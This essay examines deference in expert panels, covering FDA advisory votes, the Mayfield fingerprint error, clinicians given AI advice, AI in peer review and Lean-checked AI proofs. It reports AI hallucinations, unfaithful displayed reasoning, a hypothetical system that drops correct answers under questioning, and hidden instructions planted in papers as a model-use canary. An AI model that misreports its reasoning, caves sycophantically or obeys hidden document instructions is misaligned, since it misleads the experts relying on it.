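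In the model, an estimated 55% of temporary members and 38% of regular members heeded earlier votes. Each estimate has a margin of error of several points, so the gap could be smaller, but first-time members were also more likely to vote with the majority of votes already cast. The FDA often invites temporary members for their knowledge of a particular disease or method, and they made up half the participants in the meetings analysed in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. If Newham and Midjord are right, voting one after another tended to hide the assessments that the FDA had specially invited these members to give.

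However, a herd vote in this model is not always deference. Members explained their votes as they cast them, so a colleague's argument could have changed a later voter's mind. The model doesn't include such arguments, so the change would be treated as an effect of the earlier votes. Urfalino and Costa found signs of this in the few cases where members publicly switched their votes before the reform. At one meeting, a member changed from no to yes after hearing that colleagues who had voted yes shared the same reservation. At two others, members switched after discussion resumed during the vote. Some of the 9% may therefore have been independent persuasion. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any deference during the discussion before the vote.

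### Whether the discussion changed

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. Chan and Markou argue that someone who expects to hear other people's votes can stay passive during the discussion, since she will learn their views later without having to ask, while someone who must vote without hearing the others has more reason to ask questions first. The voting rule could therefore affect the discussion even though the vote comes at the end of the day.

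They tested this on transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, with 1,091 votes on drugs and devices. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% before the change to 26% after it. With differences between the meetings held constant, such as the kind of product and who sat on the committee, the estimated fall was smaller, from 45% to 32%.

To measure how varied each discussion was, Chan and Markou used software that turns words into points in a 100-dimensional space and places words with similar meanings close together. The more topics a discussion covers, the more widely its points spread. After the change, the spread increased by an average of about 3% in each dimension. The increase was modest, but the yearly figures jump between 2006 and 2008 rather than rising gradually.

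Other measures changed in the direction the researchers expected. The share of questions that mentioned another committee member by name, which the researchers treated as questions to that member, rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Talking time became more equal. According to software that scores language for psychological traits, members also spoke more positively and more spontaneously, and differed less in the confidence and status they projected.

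Chan and Markou then estimated how much of the fall in unanimity came through the more varied discussion. They measured effects on the log-odds of a unanimous vote, a scale on which separate effects add up. More varied discussion lowered the log-odds by 0.273, and everything else about the new rule, including the end of herding, lowered them by 0.247. More varied discussion therefore accounts for 0.273/(0.273 + 0.247), or 52.5%, of the fall.

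The remaining effect was not statistically significant. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan concludes that "it's not that individuals are being influenced by what other people say" when they vote. That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The standard error of the remaining effect is 0.230, so the data are compatible both with no herding and with herding strong enough to explain the whole fall.

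Newham and Midjord's model has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that discussion was equally informative under both rules. In their simulations, herding alone produces most of the observed gap in unanimity. But if discussions before 2007 were narrower, members would have shared more of the same information and agreed more often without following anyone. This objection applies less to evidence from the order of votes, because a narrow discussion would affect the first voter as much as the last. Both explanations are probably partly right, but neither analysis can reliably measure how much each contributed.

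The estimate of 52.5% also assumes that varied discussion causes disagreement. But the disagreement may come first, since members who disagree about a drug have more to talk about. A puzzling trial result could also make discussion more varied and a unanimous vote less likely.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

Every committee switched on the same date, so none kept the old rule for comparison. Critics had also been attacking the FDA since 2004, when Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx over safety concerns, and reporters had revealed that some committee members had financial ties to drug companies. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* (2007) describes draft rules on members' financial interests from the same autumn, following a new law. Members who knew that the public was watching more closely might have asked harder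 questions under any voting rule.

Chan and Markou checked several of these possibilities. Their results held when they compared only the three years on either side of the change, only meetings with the same chair, or only committees where at least three-quarters of the members had served in both periods. They also found no clear change in public interest in the committees, as measured by web searches and newspaper articles. These checks make a gradual trend or a change of personnel less likely to explain the results, but they do not address other reforms introduced at almost the same time.

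One such reform was in the voting guidance itself, where the FDA encouraged chairs "to generate a robust discussion" before any vote and to ask every member for their views, so that the committee would hear any concern that might affect someone's vote. If chairs followed this advice, discussions would have become broader even without any new incentive for members to ask questions. The comparison may therefore show the combined effect of simultaneous voting and better chairing.

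Urfalino and Costa report a less dramatic change in the votes themselves. In a smaller sample of 38 votes before the reform and 83 after it, the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%. But the share with a non-unanimous majority of at least three-quarters rose from 24% to 35%, so the total share with at least a three-quarters majority hardly changed. This would make sense if the reform mostly led one or two members per committee to dissent where they would previously have gone along.

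### Safety problems after approval

To check whether fewer unanimous votes meant better recommendations, Chan and Markou looked at what later happened to 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted market withdrawals for safety or efficacy reasons, as well as boxed warnings, the most serious safety warnings the FDA requires on a drug's label.

| Later outcome | Drugs judged by voting in turn | Drugs judged by simultaneous voting |
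|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning but given one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Approved with a boxed warning that the FDA later strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three figures improved after the change, and stricter committees were not the reason, since they recommended 72% of new drugs, up from 67%. But there were only eleven withdrawals in total, so chance could explain the difference between the two periods. Older drugs had also been on sale longer, giving problems more time to emerge. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant.

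Even that fall has another possible explanation. The share of approved drugs that had a boxed warning from the start rose from 39% before the change to 53% after it. Better discussion may have helped committees notice risks early. The FDA may also have responded to criticism over Vioxx by demanding warnings at approval that it would once have added later. The records also cover only mistakes in one direction. If a committee wrongly advised against a good drug, the drug rarely reached the market, and nobody can count the patients it would have helped.

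### If simultaneous voting works through discussion

If Chan and Markou are right about the main reason for the change, simultaneous voting helps because members who cannot copy one another's verdicts seek out one another's reasons. Keeping verdicts separate would then encourage independent persuasion as well as protect against deference.

Panel members would therefore need to know from the start that they will vote without seeing other votes. Announcing a simultaneous vote at the last minute would prevent herding during the vote, but would come too late to improve the discussion. Replacing the discussion with separate private votes would remove most of the benefit. The same reasoning raises a doubt about NIH study sections. Their members know they will hear the assigned reviewers' scores before recording their own, so they may have less reason to press for explanations.

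An experimenter could test the idea by having every panel vote simultaneously but telling only half the panels in advance. If the members who knew asked more questions and judged more accurately, their expectations about the vote must have made the difference. If the two groups did equally well, simultaneous voting would have to work mainly by preventing herding.

Separate evidence suggests that discussion on these committees is worthwhile. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) models meetings from 2007 to 2020 and estimates that cutting the time for questions and answers would generally make recommendations much less accurate. It also infers that most committees continue until nearly everyone is ready to stop, which makes it hard to silence a dissenter. But in the model, members learn from the answers of company and FDA staff, and no member knows anything that the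 others don't. The results therefore support questioning the presenters, but don't show how much members gain from questioning one another.

### Who speaks late

Panel members can still influence one another before a simultaneous vote. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski examined non-unanimous votes at meetings of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. When it voted in turn, later voters were also more likely to be in the minority, though this effect was weaker.

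This pattern is surprising if the main danger is an information cascade, in which late voters should join the majority. It may arise because early speakers set the direction of the discussion. A member who raises a safety problem early gives colleagues several hours to think about it, and some may come to share the concern. A member who raises the same problem late may simply be outvoted. Broniatowski's data cannot show whether early speakers persuaded their colleagues or their colleagues deferred to them, but hiding the votes would not help late speakers in either case. The ICML reviewers, who showed no such effect, had already put their views in writing.

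Broniatowski's sample also shows that this panel sometimes voted simultaneously before 2007. Chan and Markou treat all meetings before August of that year as sequential. If they misclassified some device meetings, the real difference between the two voting rules may be larger than they report.

*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* covers 536 participants in 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016, all after the reform. Participants who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority or abstain, possibly because they had objections to explain. A chair who hears a lot from one person should therefore not assume that the rest of the panel agrees with that person.

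### Four experts and one wrong fingerprint

Drug committees discuss a case together, whereas fingerprint examiners usually check one another's work in sequence. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it abroad for help with identification. A computer search at the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) produced 20 possible matches, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners attributed the print to Mayfield, and a court-appointed expert later reached the same conclusion. The FBI arrested him on 6 May and held him for two weeks. The print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

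The Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog at the US Department of Justice (DOJ OIG), reviewed the case in 2006. Its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* draws on interviews and laboratory records to describe what each examiner did. The four had very different information about one another's conclusions.

| Examiner | Earlier conclusions he knew of | What he did |
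|---|---|---|
| Green, the first FBI examiner | None | Compared the print with the computer's candidates |
| Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract | Green's match | Checked the match, after waiting for Mayfield's original inked prints |
| Wieners, head of the unit | Green's and Massey's matches | Reviewed their results without a complete examination of his own |
| Moses, the court's expert | The FBI's match | Reviewed the identification for the court |

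The FBI's *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case*, from May 2004, described the match as "independently analyzed" and confirmed by an outside expert. Moses was independent in that he did not work for the FBI, but he knew its conclusion, and he later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners told investigators that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. Like Ruth's vote, his agreement therefore added little evidence.

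It is harder to say whether Massey deferred. He declined to be interviewed and left no notes on his reasoning. A panel of outside fingerprint experts convened by the FBI concluded that knowledge of Green's result had "tainted" the later examinations. The DOJ OIG, however, did not find enough evidence to conclude that the checking procedure had biased Massey. Its investigators found no sign that he had rushed, he did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion sway him.

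The investigators also thought it significant that Moses had made the same mistake, since he had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI colleague. This makes workplace pressure a less likely cause of the error, but it does less to rule out deference, because Moses knew the FBI's conclusion and could have trusted its examiners without feeling pressured to agree.

### When experts share a mistake

The examiners may have agreed mainly because the prints were so similar. Examiners compare the points where the ridges of a fingerprint end or split. DOJ OIG found that as many as ten such points were arranged similarly on Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, which is extremely unusual. Moses had never seen or read of prints from two people that shared even eight.

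The computer search made a coincidence of this kind more likely. It compares a print with millions of others and returns the closest ones, so if the true source is missing from the database, examiners receive the wrong prints that are easiest to mistake for a match. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board investigating such errors told DOJ OIG that he had seen 25 to 30 false matches, all but one of which involved a computer search. Four examiners who had never heard of one another could have made correlated errors on such a print, like the chicken watchers who all relied on the same sign.

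Careful examination could still have prevented the mistake, because the prints visibly differed. Green had also marked five features in the Madrid print that turned out not to exist on Daoud's finger. They were ambiguous at best in the blurred original, and he seems to have read them into it after seeing Mayfield's clear print. An examiner who records the unknown print's features before looking at any candidate print can at least tell afterwards which ones he added.

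On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police's comparison had come out negative, and it sent an examiner to Madrid to explain its reasons for the match. According to DOJ OIG, the Spanish laboratory agreed to look again in light of his presentation. On 19 May, the same day that Moses confirmed the match, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified Daoud. The FBI should have given their doubts a lot of weight by then, because they had heard the case for the match and could still have been persuaded by it. But the FBI had been too confident in its own examiners to seriously reconsider. Wieners admitted that the FBI laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had not had Mayfield's background, which included representing a convicted terrorist and being a Muslim. The FBI did not know his religion when it first made the match.

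### Blind verification

The outside panel recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's result. Under the FBI's procedure at the time, verifiers knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Disagreeing was also awkward, because a supervisor then had to settle the dispute and might decide that one of the examiners had made an error.

If a laboratory sends only its matches for checking, every verifier can guess what the first examiner concluded, even with no name on the form. To keep verifiers blind, the laboratory must also give them pairs of prints that the first examiner thought did not match or could not decide.

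FBI verifiers hardly ever disagreed with the first examiner. Wieners had never had to resolve a dispute since taking over the unit in 2001, although it had made thousands of identifications. DOJ OIG noted that this could mean either that first examiners were careful or that the check caught little. The record is consistent with both explanations. If first examiners were wrong once in ten thousand matches, several thousand identifications would probably contain no errors for a verifier to catch. If they were wrong once in a thousand, there would probably have been several errors, and the verifiers would have missed them all. Measuring how well a check works requires testing it on prints whose true source is known.

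Bradford Ulery and co-authors ran a test of this kind in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They asked 169 examiners to judge about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744, so an average of about 23 examiners saw each pair. Examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of those where they came from the same person. Ulery and co-authors also compared different examiners' verdicts on the same pair, which is like blind verification because nobody had seen anyone else's answer. A second examination would have caught all of the false matches and most of the missed ones.

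This suggests that most false matches are one examiner's mistake and don't come from prints that would mislead everyone. The Mayfield print seems to have been an exception, and a blind verifier might well have made the same mistake. The test involved only a handful of false matches, from volunteers who knew they were taking part in a study, so it can't show how often such exceptions occur in real cases. It also didn't include verifiers who knew the first result. To find out how much difference blinding itself makes, researchers would have to give the same false matches to two groups of examiners and tell only one group that a colleague had already declared a match.

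## Expert reviewers who are given an AI's opinion

Researchers who study real panels rarely know when the first opinion was wrong. In studies of AI advice, experimenters choose the advice, so they can show participants an opinion they know is wrong. Many of these studies involve doctors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

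| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Right-hand factor (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.99 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.08 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.51 |

The last column applies Goldman's formula to the radiologists' agreement with the suggestions. A radiologist agreed with a correct suggestion whenever she rated the image correctly, and could agree with a wrong one only when she rated the image incorrectly. The inexperienced radiologists therefore agreed with 79.7% of the correct suggestions and at most 80.2% of the wrong ones, which gives a factor of at least 79.7/80.2, or 0.99. The factor would be higher if some of them chose a third rating that was also wrong. But if most of the errors copied the suggestion, as the steep fall in accuracy implies, the inexperienced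 radiologists were close to being non-discriminating reflectors. The suggestions in the main set were right 70% of the time. Agreement from a very experienced radiologist would raise the probability that a suggestion was right to at least 78%, while agreement from an inexperienced one might not raise it at all.

A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. The study also compares images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, not to images without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes were over-reliance, which means following an AI system's wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been right.

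A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did have a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, correct AI advice raised the chance (presumably the odds) of an accurate decision tenfold, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Advice with both effects can improve doctors' decisions on average while making the doctors worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose doctors are right 60% of the time alone, 94% of the time with correct advice and 30% of the time with wrong advice. The advice will make them more accurate on average if the AI is right in more than about 47% of cases. But when the AI is wrong, they will be right only half as often as they would have been without its advice. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses may be happy with this trade-off, but it should concern a regulator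 that counts on doctors to check the AI.

Inexperienced doctors seem to gain the most from good advice and lose the most from bad advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's list of possible diagnoses significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not that of specialists, and that the gains shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased. A doctor who cannot diagnose a rare blood disease alone will also struggle to judge whether the AI's diagnosis is correct.

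Doctors can also give AI advice too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without. That difference could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors with access would have done better by copying the model's answers, so they either failed to get good answers from it or discounted them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so giving their advice too little weight now does more harm.

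Working specialists can catch at least some kinds of AI error. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used a medical language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed. Some hallucinations were also easy to check. In one, AMIE described a feature of the heart that the scan report did not mention. A doctor can catch that error by reading the report, but it would be harder to notice that AMIE had given too much weight to a feature that was there.

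AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about a hallucination. This is reassuring only if it also keeps its correct answers when a doctor questions them. A system that changes its answer whenever a doctor questions it would leave the doctor with her own opinion and the false impression that the AI's assessment supports it.

### Before or after the doctor's own view

The simplest way to measure over-reliance is to ask doctors for a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone, then diagnosed the same cases with a model's help later that day. With this design, researchers can see each correct diagnosis that a doctor gave up after reading a wrong suggestion.

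The design has two weaknesses for this purpose. No group of doctors reviewed the cases a second time without the advice, so we cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of thinking again. The doctors also could not consult textbooks or websites in either round. If a model suggested a rare disease that a doctor barely remembered, she had to take the suggestion on trust or ignore it. In ordinary practice, she could have looked it up and been persuaded.

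Some AI systems now give advice before the doctor has formed any view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance on a system that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information. Advice at this stage can affect what the doctor asks the patient as well as what she concludes from the answers. If the AI's advice leads her not to ask about a symptom, she can assess her evidence independently and still repeat the AI's mistake.

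Asking for the doctor's own view first would prevent this, but it would be less convenient. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. People tend to prefer designs that let them check the answer only superficially.

### Whether explanations help

The evidence so far suggests that explanations may not help doctors reject wrong AI advice, even though participants in the puzzle experiments usually rejected bad arguments. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. In some research, specific explanations seemed to make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

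In one study that Lack and colleagues describe, many participants failed to notice when explanations of the same AI output emphasised opposite features. Some saw that an explanation contradicted established medical facts but still deferred to the AI, concluding that "the model must know something I don't".

Expertise seems to help here too. Xu and colleagues compared several formats for explaining an AI's diagnoses of skin conditions. Lay people became more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced primary care doctors resisted it better.

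Medical explanations may work less well than arguments about puzzles because doctors cannot check them as thoroughly. Anyone can check each step of the proof about Paul and Linda. If an explanation points to a shadow on a scan, the doctor can confirm that the shadow is there, but not that it matters as much as the AI's verdict implies. The medical education review reports that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify. Evidence about explanations is also limited. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most studies of doctors and language models have measured whether the model's diagnoses were correct, not how its explanations affected doctors' decisions.

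### Displayed reasoning

Many language models produce a chain of thought, a text that works through a problem before the final answer. Lack and colleagues argue that showing this text to users encourages them to treat the model as an authority. When the model seems to make an assumption and then revise it, the text resembles a person's reasoning, so readers come to see the model as something that could judge on their behalf. This alone does not make them defer, just as we wouldn't ask most people to calculate a drug dose even though they can think. Readers defer if they also believe that the model is better at the task than they are, and long-standing ideas about the objectivity of machines encourage that belief.

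The displayed text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Studies have found that chains of thought do not always reflect the process behind the output, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their outputs, although chains of thought may still help make those outputs more accurate.

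The paper makes a conceptual argument, with no experiment or participants. It doesn't show that displayed reasoning increases deference, and its authors say that it need not. The clinical studies they cite mostly tested other kinds of explanation, such as highlighted features.

The recommendation also seems too broad for expert review. A reviewer who can check an argument doesn't need to know whether it describes the process that produced it. If an AI system points out that a paper's percentages add up to 104, the reviewer can do the sum herself. Faithfulness matters when she can't check the argument and instead trusts the conclusion because the argument seems careful. Removing the reasoning might prevent some misplaced trust in that case, but it would leave a reviewer like Omar with only a verdict, which he could accept or ignore but not assess.

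### Two rules for reviewers

Conference organisers have tested AI assistance on a much larger scale than hospitals. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML, which received more than 24,000 papers in 2026. A conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models. A permissive policy let them use models to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

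Authors could insist on the conservative policy. Among the papers whose authors did not, the organisers moved a randomly chosen tenth to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one.

| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
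| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length is clearly more than chance. Area chairs also rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length removed half of that difference. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that people rate reviews more highly when useless text is added to them.

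Some papers under the permissive policy had reviewers who were working under the ban, which makes the two policies harder to compare. A second part of the trial avoided this problem by taking reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and randomly assigning each of them to one. On the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average. Reviewers under the permissive policy wrote about 200 characters more, and area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

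The trial doesn't show that AI assistance has no effect on reviewers' judgement, because it randomly assigned rules about AI use and many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers covered by the ban, directing any model given the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This check flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, suggested far more use. In a sample of reviews, it classified only 48% of those by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy.

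If those figures are right, the policy changed whether AI helped write the review in only about 13% of cases. Suppose AI help raises a reviewer's score by half a point on average, which would be a large effect on a six-point scale. The average scores of the two groups would then differ by only 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.06 points. The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.07, so the trial could have missed an effect of that size.

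Kim and colleagues reply that the policies did change reviewers' behaviour, so non-compliance alone can't explain the null results. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some use of a language model, compared with 22.5% under the ban. If the gap was really that large, an average effect of half a point from any use would have shown up clearly. But reviewers mostly reported using the models to polish their text and help them understand the paper. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these uses leave scores unchanged on average. It provides little evidence about what happens when a reviewer asks an AI system for its opinion, because both policies banned that.

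Reviewers could also become less independent without changing the overall average score. If several reviewers of a paper consult the same model, its mistakes may push their scores in the same direction. Their errors would then cancel less when averaged, so papers' average scores would vary more. Their standard deviation was no higher under the permissive policy (0.72) than under the ban (0.74), but the same weak contrast between the groups would have diluted any effect.

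### Comments without a verdict

At another machine learning conference, ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on the reviews themselves. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers who had submitted a review received an email with optional suggestions for making it clearer, more specific or more polite. One reviewer had written that a paper did not seem suitable for ICLR, and the system suggested explaining why.

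Thakkar and others ran a randomised experiment on this system with more than 20,000 reviews. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative.

These revisions are poor evidence that reviewers deferred to the AI about the papers, because the AI did not say whether a paper was good. A reviewer who explains an objection more fully has not given it up. Being asked for reasons may even make reviewers more independent, since a reviewer who tries to explain a vague complaint may find no good reason for it.

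Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed some of the reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but questioned whether the suggestions had much substance. They resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their authority to evaluate the paper. This suggests that reviewers are more willing to accept help with their wording than with their verdicts. But interviews are weak evidence about deference, since reviewers may not admit to it, like the puzzle-solvers who took the experimenters' word.

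AAAI-26, a general AI conference, gave all 22,977 papers in full review an AI review. Each AI review was clearly labelled and discussed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, so reviewers saw the AI's reasons without an explicit verdict. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of participants. Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to find. Only 14% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 56% said it had not.

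The gap between 47% and 14% might mean that reviewers gave the AI too little weight. It might also be reasonable, since respondents found the AI reviews more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues, and a flaw that is hard to find may still be unimportant. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human reviews at finding technical errors but also more likely to contain technical errors of their own, so each objection needed checking. Because every paper received an AI review, there is no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed decisions more than people realised.

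### When the experts' answer was wrong

In theoretical physics, an expert who disagrees with an AI system can often settle the matter by redoing the calculation. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, built with a colleague from unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them, judged by the answers supplied by the problems' contributors.

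The physicists gave the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong on the others. According to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article from a Chinese popular science outlet, the model still gave its own answers as correct and identified subtle errors in several of the human ones. After the physicists rechecked the solutions, the model's score rose to 49 out of 50.

This was independent persuasion, because the physicists had good reason to trust their own answers and changed their minds after finding specific errors. But disagreement prompted them to look for those errors. If a contributor and the model had made the same mistake on a problem, their answers would have matched and the physicists would have had no reason to recheck it.

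### The Yang–Mills committee

Experts face a harder task when an AI's argument is too long to check by hand. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave five physicists and mathematicians an AI-written proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and proving that it exists means showing that it is mathematically well defined. The proof was 1,147 pages long, according to 果壳, and came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

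On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that their committee was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code corresponded to the proof in ordinary language. They had finished by 25 November. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was whether the formal proof proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced, not whether it was valid, "which a computer settles".

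The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem can be too weak in this way if some other theory could also have the properties it lists. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on, which no proof checker would have detected.

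The five experts therefore did more than endorse the computer's result. They could have rejected the claim even though Lean had accepted the proof, and for a time they had grounds to. But they reported jointly, so an outsider can't tell whether all five examined every definition or some relied on the others. Their agreement on a given definition may reflect anywhere from one to five assessments.

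### What Lean certifies

A mathematician using Lean writes a statement and its proof as code. A core program called the kernel then checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such checks, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Someone might write it in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", but 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement.

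That mistake does no lasting harm, because nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally applied only to numbers that are both odd and even, it would be true because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

The gap between a paper's claim and its Lean code can be large. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have believed that the computer had verified the conjecture. *Notes on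 Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that mathematicians have also disputed whether the formal statement of another OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, faithfully captures the informal one.

An expert in Lean can usually judge a short statement at a glance, but some statements rest on many definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its main statement, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If a group on the list were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof could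 exist.

Lean can also find mistakes that human readers have missed. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification over several decades. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that while translating the proof, they found a problem in a published argument for one of its component theorems and had to take a different route. Mathematicians usually take a published theorem as given when they build on it, but Lean's kernel checks each step regardless of where it was published.

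### Is relying on a checker deference?

The Yang–Mills committee's acceptance of the formal proof meets the definition of direct deference. The members accepted that the proof was valid because a computer program accepted it, not because they had followed every step. However, they deferred only about whether the formal theorem follows from its premises. They judged for themselves whether the theorem means that Yang–Mills theory exists.

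Their deference to Lean was also better founded than a junior radiologist's deference to an AI's rating. The kernel almost always accepts valid proofs and almost never accepts invalid ones, so its acceptance has an enormous likelihood ratio. Its verdict does not depend on the author's reputation or on how convincing the argument sounds. Mathematicians also know what the kernel checks and what it leaves out. Lack and colleagues hold that relying on a tool such as a calculator is legitimate because its users have this kind of understanding. The committee used that understanding to decide where to direct their own efforts.

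Even so, a Lean check counts as only one assessment of the proof's steps, however many experts cite it. Lean has had a soundness bug that could let it accept an invalid proof, and everyone who relied on the affected version would have made the same mistake. Rerunning the code on another computer guards against a false report that the check succeeded, but not against a fault in Lean's kernel. A separate checker, written by different people, would provide a second assessment.

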